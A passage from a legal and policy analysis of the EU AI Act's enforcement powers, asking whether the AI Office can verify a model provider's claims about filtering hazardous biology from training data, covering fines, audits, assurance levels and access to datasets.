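The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically excludes anyone. Applying them strictly would leave it with few candidates. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as thin. People who know how to test for dangerous biological knowledge have often gained their experience by working for AI companies. If the Commission were lenient, however, the company would have an easy way to attack a result it dislikes.

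The regulation gives the company only a limited say over the experts. The company can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed so much that their independence is in serious doubt, or who fails to protect confidential information. Experts must declare their interests and follow security protocols throughout their appointment. The protocols matter here because a list of the topics that a filter missed would be useful to an attacker.

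### Orders, commitments and urgent action

If the test shows that the model knows a lot about dangerous pathogens, the Commission can order the company to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can request where necessary and appropriate. It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and authorised representatives. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

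The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a company had misdescribed its filter in the technical documentation, the Commission could order a correction without testing anything. It could order new safeguards because the filter had failed only after an evaluation had raised serious concern. Article 93 attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, so in principle the Commission could order withdrawal, the most drastic measure, without an evaluation. However, it would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary if it hadn't tested the model.

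None of these measures can repair the filter, so the company would have to rely on other safeguards. If it had published the weights, a recall would stop new downloads from its own site but wouldn't reach the copies people already had.

A provider may prefer to negotiate. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue before it requests measures, and a provider of a model with systemic risk can use it to offer commitments. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The provider could commit to adding safeguards now and measuring recall on real documents before training its next model. The Commission would get a faster result but might never establish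 whether the original claim was false.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. A dangerous model alone isn't enough. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far suggests the company broke a specific duty. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and Article 101 only authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings on fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability.

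### The provider's defence and the time limit

Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the March draft, gives the minimum as 14 days. The response can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that only contain evidence, so a company could attach its filtering logs.

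Whether 21 days is enough depends on the dispute. A company that has kept its data and code could probably rerun a filter on part of the data in that time, since filtering takes little computing power. Having virologists label a new sample of documents would take much longer. The company can request an extension, but the Commission can disregard anything that arrives after the deadline.

The company also receives the documents that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities, but they may not share it with the company's staff. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm the person who submitted it more than it would help the defence. An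 anonymous engineer might need this protection, because a precise account of which files the filter had missed could reveal who wrote it.

The Commission has five years from the date of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or is repeated, the five years start when it stops. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting documents or access, or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time when a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

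For a false answer, the five years would normally run from the day the company sent it. A failure to reduce a risk could continue for as long as the model was on the market, and the five years would start only when the failure ended. Signatories only have to keep their records for ten years after a model's launch, so the Commission could still impose a fine after the provider was free to destroy the evidence.

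The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it based its decision to close it on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the provider breaks its binding commitments. A company that ended a case by giving a false figure for recall could therefore see the case reopened if the truth came out.

### What the fines are for

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

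- breaches the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- fails to provide access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for every breach it covers, so a model provider risks as large a fine for a misleading answer as for breaching a safety duty. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 has no lower maximum for failures to provide information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article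 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, covers misleading information about AI systems.

The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take into account the provider's commitments, including those in the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It is less clear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day it fails to answer. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the power refers only to fines.

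### Proving that an answer was misleading

To fine the company for a misleading answer, the Commission would have to prove that the company intentionally or negligently gave it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the filter worked badly.

The statement that the company filtered all its data would be easier to disprove. Processing logs or internal messages showing that the final phase bypassed the filter would be enough. The company might say that its engineers made an honest mistake, but the Commission only has to find negligence. A company that tells a regulator it filtered everything, without checking that it had, looks negligent.

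It would be harder to prove that the 95% figure is misleading, because the filter did catch 95% of the artificial documents. The figure misleads only if the company presented it as the result for real training data. Much would depend on how the Commission worded its request. If it had asked only for a description of the filter, the company could argue that it had answered the question. If it had asked which documents the company used to measure recall, an answer that left out that they were artificial would be incomplete, which is easier to prove.

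What the company knew also matters. If it reported the 95% figure before training any comparison models on unfiltered data, it might have acted with reasonable care. Its answer would be much harder to defend if it repeated the figure after a comparison had shown that the filter made little difference, and didn't mention that result.

In the invented case, the company first made its claim in a Model Report, which it sent under the Code and not in response to an Article 91 request. Under the wording of Article 101, the fine for supplying misleading information could cover either anything a provider gives the Commission or only its answers to such requests. The Commission can avoid this problem by sending an Article 91 request for the company to confirm the figures in its report. If the company repeats a false claim in its reply, the fine clearly applies. The Commission can do the same for claims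 in a blog post or a model card, as long as it needs the information to assess compliance.

### Proving a breach of a safety duty

To fine a company for breaching a safety duty, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to do something Article 55 requires, such as assessing and reducing the model's systemic risks. A false statement about a filter doesn't in itself breach Article 55, because the Act doesn't oblige anyone to filter.

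The Commission could argue that the company didn't do enough to reduce the risk. It would need evidence that the model could give someone dangerous help and that the company's other safeguards didn't make up for the failed filter. The company might well win if its refusal training and monitoring worked, since it sells access to the model and controls how people use it. A company that had published the model's weights would be in a weaker position, because the filter might be its only lasting safeguard.

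The Commission could argue instead that the company didn't assess the risk properly. The company concluded that the risk was acceptable partly because of a figure that was unrelated to real training data and didn't cover the final phase. This would be easier to prove, since the Commission wouldn't have to show that the model could help someone cause harm. But if the company had also tested the finished model thoroughly and found little dangerous knowledge, it could say that its assessment was sound even without the filter.

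The company's promises under the Code don't change what the Commission has to prove. By signing, the company agreed to describe the limitations of its safeguards in its Model Report, and it didn't. But Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act, not the Code. The omission would mainly make it harder for the company to use the Code as evidence that it had complied with Article 55.

A false description of the filter in the technical documentation would be simpler to deal with. The Act requires that documentation, so the Commission could treat the false description as a breach without proving any danger. But it would need a specific statement to disprove, and a provider can fill in the data curation field with a few general sentences.

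A provider that has measured nothing can truthfully say so, and the Commission can't then fine it for giving a misleading answer. The Commission could only use the answer as evidence that the provider had failed to assess the risk, and that argument would be weak if the provider had never relied on the filter in its safety case.

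## Three views on whether this counts as verification

Whether these duties and powers amount to verification depends partly on what the word means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing what a model or company is like. Under these definitions, confirming that a filter processed every training document is verification, whereas testing how well a model answers questions about pathogens is evaluation.

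People take three main positions on the EU's process, which we have named ourselves. On the enforcement view, the process is verification enough, because a provider has good reason to be accurate if it must answer the Commission, may face a test and can be fined for a misleading answer. On the self-reporting view, the AI Office mostly collects statements, because nobody routinely compares them with the data. On the outcome view, the office should measure what a model can do and doesn't need to confirm the filter. Hardly anyone has argued these positions about weapons filters specifically, so most of the statements below are about the AI Act, training data or audits in general.

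### The enforcement view

The Commission talks about monitoring and compliance. Recital 164 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the AI Office should be able to "monitor the effective implementation of and compliance with" the duties of model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has stressed that cooperation is no longer voluntary. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that a member of the European Parliament asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied in part that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. When enforcement began, she called it "an important step towards AI that people and businesses can understand and trust" (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers do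 use the word "verify", as in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), which describes requests for information as a way to verify that providers comply, with the Commission's own evaluation as a possible next step.

On this view, the office doesn't need to look at any training documents. The provider knows which files its filter processed, or can find out, and the Commission can compel it to answer. A false answer stays on record, and an engineer, a later test or an old log could expose it years later. Telling the truth is usually less risky. Since the Act doesn't oblige anyone to filter, a provider can admit that its filter is weak and point to its other safeguards.

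Enforceable duties can also catch honest mistakes, because the Commission can fine a provider for negligence. The invented company described earlier forgot to filter the final phase of its training data. Before its lawyers signed a reply to an Article 91 request, they would probably ask the engineers for the processing logs. Somebody might then notice the missing phase, in which case the Commission would get a correct answer without inspecting anything.

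Christoph partly supports this with the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph writes that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality still "recalibrated" once they saw the Commission ask detailed questions. He gives no evidence of what they changed, so this is more an informed impression than a finding.

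Supervision in other sectors also starts with information from the companies themselves. Companies prepare their own financial accounts, and aircraft manufacturers produce much of the evidence that their designs are safe. Yet financial and aviation supervision involve more than self-reporting.

But supervisors in those sectors don't rely on records and penalties alone. Independent auditors examine a listed company's accounts, and aviation authorities approve designs before aircraft carry passengers. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, which the AI Act doesn't require of model providers. The EU's rules on foreign subsidies let the Commission inspect a company's offices unannounced. It inspected the Irish offices of the shopping platform Temu in December 2025 and now alleges that Temu failed to hand over several requested documents,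 including some about its IT systems, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act provide for requests, tests and orders, but not for unannounced inspections.

When supervisors have relied too heavily on companies' own statements, the results have sometimes been terrible. Brundage and colleagues cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against excessive self-certification. Boeing risked heavy penalties and far worse commercial damage if its aircraft were unsafe, but those risks didn't prevent the crashes.

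The deterrent also depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could save €30 million by launching on time instead of repairing its filter and training the model again. The maximum fine would be €300 million. On financial grounds alone, a false answer would be profitable unless the provider put the chance of exposure above 10%. That threshold would be higher if it expected less than the maximum fine. Damage to its reputation would make lying less attractive, but if nobody inspects the data, the chance of exposure may be below 10%.

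The Commission doesn't seem to think enforceable answers are enough. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission doesn't want to rely solely on what providers say about their most advanced models and is building secure environments to test them. The enforcement view is strongest when providers expect such checks, so it partly depends on the Commission carrying some out.

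### The self-reporting view

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in different countries, comes closest to making this argument about filtering, although its subject is copyright. It says the AI Office relies on providers to report their own data sources and filtering methods, and no continuous monitoring shows whether the filters they describe exist or work. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) adds that the office mainly investigates complaints and doesn't proactively audit training data, so weaknesses in filtering may go undetected.

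The argument is stronger for weapons-related text than for copyrighted text. A newspaper can prompt a model for articles the paper has published and complain if the model reproduces them. Hazardous virology has no comparable owner, so no outsider has both a reason to look for it and a simple test for whether a filter missed it.

Giving the office more documentation wouldn't necessarily help it verify providers' claims. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic analysis of responsible AI, distinguishes how auditable a provider makes itself from how much independent capacity outsiders have. If the provider controls the process, more documentation increases only its auditability. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also finds that fully validating the quality of training data often takes more access than current policy requires. One proposed remedy is to let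 outsiders ask whether a particular document was in the training set, but someone would still need access to the training data to check the provider's answers.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry, which they call companies "checking their own homework", though they don't direct it at the EU's process. They also draw a lesson from the "expectations gap" in finance, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Similarly, people who hear that the AI Office supervises a model whose provider says it filtered out weapons-related text may assume that someone at the office has checked the filtering.

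### Four levels of assurance

For years, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, and researchers argued about whether this "black-box" access was enough. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators still had nothing more in December 2025. They conclude that meaningful assurance takes more, and they divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much auditors see for themselves rather than take on trust.

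At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They interview key staff and test several versions of the system, and they can switch off the programs that block dangerous questions and answers. They rely on the company's attestations about how the model was trained. At AAL-2, auditors work for months and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They see subsets of the training data and samples of the training logs, interview staff from several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described.

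Below AAL-3, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit is designed to catch most concealment. It lasts several years and gives auditors the training data, full access to the models and detailed logs with cryptographic provenance. One example of such provenance is a "proof of training", which ties a model to the process that produced it. AAL-4 is meant to withstand even a well-resourced company determined to cheat. It adds tamper-evident records, checks of the computing hardware and unannounced inspections.

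Applying these levels to the invented company shows what each might find. The last column is our own inference.

| Level | Main evidence about the training data | What the auditors would probably find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The company's attestations | Neither error |
| AAL-2 | Subsets of the data, samples of logs, wider interviews | That the 95% came from artificial documents, if they repeated that test; the unfiltered phase only if their samples included it |
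| AAL-3 | The training data and detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Both errors, unless the company had compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | The same evidence, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Both errors, even if the company was trying hard to hide them |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. So even the most prominent advocates of auditing don't yet ask for all of a company's training data.

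The proposal is limited to models whose weights are private, and its authors note that only part of it applies to open models, where filtering matters most. Several of them also work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if such audits became standard. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't undermine the distinctions between the levels, which resemble those in financial auditing.

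### Where the EU's process falls on this scale

Brundage and colleagues don't rate the EU's process, but we would put the routine process below AAL-1. Both rely on the provider's word about the training data. However, an AAL-1 audit also includes weeks of independent testing, while the AI Office can accept a Model Report without any. If a provider hired outside evaluators and included their results in its report, the office would be reading the results of something like an AAL-1 audit, though those evaluators would normally have tested the model and not the filter.

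The European Commission's full powers allow much more access to the model. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request any level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. For model access alone, this is close to AAL-3.

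However, the regulation's list doesn't mention training data, and an investigation ends, whereas an AAL-3 audit continues for years. If the Commission obtained samples of the data and the logs, and could question the engineers, we would place a full investigation at about AAL-2. If it had only the model and the provider's written answers, the investigation would fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. In both cases, the Commission would lack the proof of training that could rule out a carefully constructed false account.

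The routine process doesn't verify a filtering claim under Brundage and colleagues' definition, because nobody confirms that the claim is true. A full investigation could meet the definition, depending on what the Commission obtained.

### How strong is the self-reporting objection?

The levels reflect the evidence that auditors see, not a company's incentives to tell the truth. A company that makes a false attestation in a voluntary AAL-1 audit might lose its auditor and some of its reputation. If it makes the same statement to the Commission, it also risks a heavy fine. A company's statement about its filter is therefore probably more credible in the EU's process than its level suggests.

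Supporters of the enforcement view can also answer that a regulator doesn't have to check every filter. If providers can't predict which claims the Commission will investigate, checking a few gives all of them a reason to be careful. The office also has a whistleblower tool, and Brundage and colleagues include protected channels for employees among the safeguards they want at the highest levels of assurance. In the invented case, an engineer's report could expose the unfiltered phase even if an AAL-2 audit's samples missed it.

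The complaint that the office only reacts is partly out of date. The two papers on copyright appeared in December 2025, before the Commission had any enforcement powers over model providers. Since then, according to Mondaq, the office has sent requests to companies because they hadn't published a summary of their training content, so it didn't need to wait for a rights holder to complain. But the office could see from the outside that those summaries were missing, and it can't detect a gap in a filter that way.

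The cost of audits is a weak reason to keep the current process. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent its safety questions to around ten companies with the most advanced models. One AAL-2 audit of each would cost roughly $10 million or more, which is small compared with what these companies spend on training. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep them, and propose that private auditors do most of the work under public oversight.

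All this shows that self-reporting under threat of penalty can be fairly reliable, but not that anyone has compared the report with the data. On the self-reporting view, that comparison is missing.

### The outcome view

The Code of Practice roughly follows the logic that the AI Office should only test the model and ignore whether a filter worked, though nobody prominent seems to have argued for this. The Code lets signatories choose their own safeguards and requires raw evidence only from tests of the finished model. On this reasoning, a filter is one of several ways to reduce danger, and a regulator that inspected it closely would be supervising the method when the law is concerned with the danger.

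There are good reasons for this view. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter, for example, did nothing to reduce their models' knowledge of weapons. An inspector could have confirmed every detail of how that filter worked and learned nothing useful about the risk. A company with a careless filter might still sell a safe model, because the model is weak in biology or the company's other safeguards are strong. If the office rewarded good filters, it would treat a developer that used Chen and colleagues' filter better than it treated this company.

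Brundage and colleagues warn more generally against examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole, which they call an "abstraction error." A filter is only one component, but they consider it just as much of an error to judge a company's overall risk from a test of a single model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the most explicit case for focusing on capabilities, though it discusses which models to regulate, not filters. According to the paper, it would be "more direct" for governments to base their scrutiny on what a model can do than on the amount of computing used to train it. The paper nevertheless settles for computing, because people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. The same difficulty applies to filtering, which a provider can't repair after training.

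EU institutions are nonetheless investing in tests. In July, the European Commission (2026) announced that it would help set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI models to support the AI Office's regulatory work. The action plan, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, promises more capacity to evaluate the most advanced models before their release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. These efforts mostly concern cybersecurity, and none involves confirming what a provider removed from its training data.

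According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that evaluating them well takes expertise and time. This is the main practical problem, and it is why the Commission sent companies guidance on external evaluation with its requests for information. If the tests are unreliable, knowing how a provider filtered its data is useful as additional evidence, especially when it conflicts with the test results.

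The reason a model appears ignorant also matters, at least for open models, because refusal training is much easier to undo than filtering. A regulator that records only which questions the model failed can't tell how long the model will stay safe.

The law also penalises misleading answers about harmless models, so it is not concerned only with risk. This is practical because regulators depend on providers' statements for most of what they know, and a provider that misdescribes its filter may be equally unreliable about how it monitors users or protects its weights. The outcome view sensibly has the AI Office prioritise dangerous models over inaccurate statements. But an office that followed this view strictly would be choosing not to verify filtering claims.

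### Four questions that divide the views

These positions are less opposed than they look. Yoshua Bengio, for example, helped write the Code's safety chapter, which relies heavily on providers' reports, and also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. People can agree on what the AI Office receives today and still disagree about four things.

The answer depends partly on what the Commission can legally demand. If it can demand the training data, or a sample of it, providers face a much more serious threat of being checked when they answer its questions, and the self-reporting objection applies only to the routine process. If it can demand only documents and access to the model, it may never check a provider's account of its filter against independent evidence.

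People also disagree about how much inspecting the data would prove. It would show what the filter did only if inspectors could measure the filter's recall and establish the data's provenance, but those who want audits assume that looking at the data would be enough.

The value of tests on the finished model is just as contested. The outcome view depends on tests that can show a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The enforcement view also requires that they be able to expose a false claim about a filter, which is harder because a model can lack knowledge for reasons unrelated to filtering.

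Much depends on whether the Commission uses its powers. In an open letter sent before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to do so "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Bengio signed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The signatories argued that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Christoph worries about a less visible failure, in which providers produce paperwork that satisfies the law but gives the office no useful information about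 safety.

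## Do the powers reach the training data?

The AI Act doesn't expressly say whether the Commission can look at the data behind a general-purpose model. Under Article 92(3), the European Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends questions to a model. Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation lists what the European Commission may ask for:

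- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it.

The access may include everything the provider's own employees have. The list of kinds of access is open-ended but doesn't mention training data. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the same kinds of access in the draft, so the Commission didn't add training data after the consultation.

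### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, everything on the list is a means of accessing the model, and a dataset isn't part of the model. A finished model consists of its weights and the code that runs them. It works without its training data, which companies that publish a model often keep private. The Act's definition supports this reading because it describes training data as something used to make a system, rather than as part of the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters".

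The best support for this reading is Article 74(12), which covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authorities that supervise these systems get "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. Under Article 74(13), an authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess the system and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. EU legislators therefore treated datasets and source code as different things, and they mentioned only source code in Article 92.

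The legislators may have granted dataset access where they saw an obvious use for it, without meaning to rule it out elsewhere. Providers of high-risk systems must meet quality requirements for their training data, so the authorities need the data to check them, while providers of general-purpose models mostly have to describe theirs. But the Commission can only compel what the law lets it compel, so it would lack this power even if the legislators never meant to withhold it.

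If the Act gives the Commission access only to the model, the implementing regulation can't extend that access to the training data either. The Commission adopted the regulation to set out the "detailed arrangements" for evaluations under Article 92, and can't use it to expand its own powers under the Act.

### The broad reading

The Commission could argue that its powers reach the training data. The open-ended list includes "all levels of access granted to employees", which could cover the data because some of a provider's engineers can open its data stores. Article 2(4) of the implementing regulation also requires the provider to open "all the elements" of the model that the Commission needs for its evaluation. The Commission may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, which requires the provider to document how it curated its data. The Commission can hardly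 tell from the weights whether that description is true.

We find this reading of Article 92 less convincing. Each of the phrases refers back to the model. The "elements" are elements of the model, and the employees' access is one example of access to the model. An engineer who may read a dataset has access to the dataset, not to the model. Access to the hosting infrastructure doesn't help much, since the servers that run a model for customers needn't hold any of its training text. Article 92(5) does require providers to "supply the information requested", and not only to give access, but this wording looks carried over from Article 91, since the paragraphs just before it deal only with access.

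The argument from purpose is better. EU courts often interpret a provision in light of its purpose, and a power to assess compliance is of little use if it doesn't cover the evidence. However, Article 91 already lets the Commission collect evidence from providers, so a court could use that article to give full effect to the Act's purpose without stretching the meaning of "model".

### Is a filter's code the model's source code?

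The Act doesn't define source code. On the narrowest reading, a model's source code is the code that runs it. The term could also cover the code that trained the model, since the model wouldn't exist without it. Filtering code is further removed from the model, because it runs before training begins and the finished model never uses it.

The wording of Article 92(3) counts against including the filter's code, because it lists source code among the "means and tools" for gaining access to the model. Unlike the code that runs a model, the filter's code doesn't help an evaluator examine the model.

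Even if filter code did count, the Commission would need more than the code. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also used a blocklist and a classifier's weights, which aren't source code in the usual sense. The Commission couldn't demand the classifier under Article 92 as a general-purpose model either, because it does only one job.

### What counts as information under Article 91

The Commission can avoid most of these problems by requesting the filter code as "additional information" under Article 91. The implementing regulation's rules on what a provider submits in its own defence refer to "source code or any other information", which suggests that the Commission regards source code as information. A filter's threshold and processing logs should also count as information.

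It is less clear whether the training documents themselves count as information. Christoph lists technical documentation and summaries of training data among the things the AI Office can require under Article 91, but a summary isn't the data. Article 74(12) again favours the provider, because it mentions datasets in addition to documentation. Legislators wouldn't have needed to add datasets if a right to see a provider's documentation already included them.

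The Commission has two good replies. The implementing regulation has rules for information that providers share through APIs in real time or close to it, so "information" must cover more than letters and reports. The second reply concerns high-risk systems that one company builds on another company's model. The national authority is entitled to the system's training data, but the company that built the system doesn't have the underlying model's training data. Under Article 75(3), an authority that can't finish its investigation for lack of information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The office must then pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure would work poorly if the office could never obtain training data. But a provider could answer that "information" here means documentation, and the Act's wording doesn't exclude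 that reading.

We think the Commission has a reasonable case for demanding samples of the training data, but a weak one for demanding the entire dataset. In the invented example, a sample of the documents that the filter kept would be direct evidence of whether it caught 95% of the hazardous biology. To request the entire dataset, the Commission would need a reason why a sample wasn't enough. The table gives our estimate of how strong the Commission's case would be for each kind of evidence.

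| Evidence | Most likely basis | The Commission's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Article 92 | Secure, because the implementing regulation lists them |
| Filter threshold and processing logs | Article 91 | Strong if the provider has made a claim about its filter |
| Filter code, blocklist and classifier | Article 91 | Fairly strong |
| Sample of documents the filter kept | Article 91 | Arguable |
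| Sample of documents the filter removed | Article 91 | Arguable, but security is a bigger problem |
| Entire training dataset | Article 91 or 92 | Weak |

Documents that the developer removed fall outside the Act's definition of training data, because the developer never trained the model on them. So even if the rules for general-purpose models included a clause like Article 74(12), it might give the Commission only the documents that passed the filter.

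### Stronger powers over AI systems

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office much stronger powers over AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. The typical case is a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. There are exceptions for some sectors, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

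For these systems, the office has the dataset access described in Article 74(12) and can carry out inspections. Under Article 75a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, inspectors can enter business premises, examine and copy data "irrespective of the medium" on which the company stores it, and question staff and record their answers. They can seal rooms and records during the visit. If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but can't review whether it is necessary.

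CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the original proposal, describes the office as gaining the power to "inspect datasets". This power is of limited use for checking weapons filters because the explicit right to datasets covers only high-risk systems. The Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for, so an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because it can provide detailed information about pathogens.

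A recruitment tool that a company built on its own model would be high-risk. Most of the tool's learnable parameters would be the model's weights, so the model's pretraining data should count as the tool's training data. But the office can use its access only as far as its task requires, and checking whether the tool treats applicants fairly doesn't require knowing how much virology text a filter missed.

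Dataset access also has little practical effect yet because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Their new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Most systems on the market before then will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

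The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set no separate start date for the power to inspect in Article 75a. That power therefore seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Inspectors can use it to check compliance with rules that already cover chatbots, such as the Act's prohibitions.

### Could an inspection of a chatbot uncover a false claim about its model?

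The AI Office can't simply inspect a chatbot company to check the filter behind its model. Article 75a gives the office these powers for supervising AI systems. The duties of model providers are in a different chapter of the Act, which the Commission enforces under Article 88 (compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, *EU AI Act*) and through Articles 91 to 93. If inspectors came to examine a chatbot and asked for the weapons filter instead, the company could object that they were using the wrong power. It could also cite recital 33 of the amendments, which says the office may not "circumvent" the limits on one power by relying on a related one. That recital covers the office's powers over systems, but a court might apply the same principle here.

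An inspector might still discover a filtering gap by chance. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people who haven't consented, if they lack reasonable safeguards. Data cleaning is one possible safeguard, so an inspector could have good reason to examine how the company behind an image-generating chatbot cleaned its training data. The logs might cover all the company's filters and show that it hadn't applied its weapons filter to data for the final phase of training. Article 75a restricts the use of such evidence to "the purpose of this Regulation". Because the regulation includes the rules on general-purpose models, the office could probably use the logs against the company in a case about the model.

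Inspectors are also limited to premises in the EU. A European developer such as Mistral AI may keep its engineers and records there, but an American company's Dublin office may hold little information about pretraining. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, and the words "irrespective of the medium" would help it argue that staff in Dublin must open files on a server in California. The company would probably reply that the article covers only premises in the EU and what the company keeps there.

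### How the Digital Services Act compares

The Commission's powers over large online platforms are older and wider than its powers under the AI Act. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Commission can conduct interviews, take statements and carry out inspections under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the biggest digital companies). The firm says the Commission has no direct power to do any of this under the AI Act unless it acts as a market surveillance authority, the role that national supervisors of AI systems have. The Digital Services Act also entitles the Commission to explanations of a platform's data, databases and algorithms.

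This comparison supports the narrow reading. When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they already had a law that mentioned databases and inspections, but they left both out of the rules for models. Two years later, they gave the AI Office similar powers over systems and didn't change Article 92. Because they left these powers out of the model rules both times, the omission is harder to explain as an oversight.

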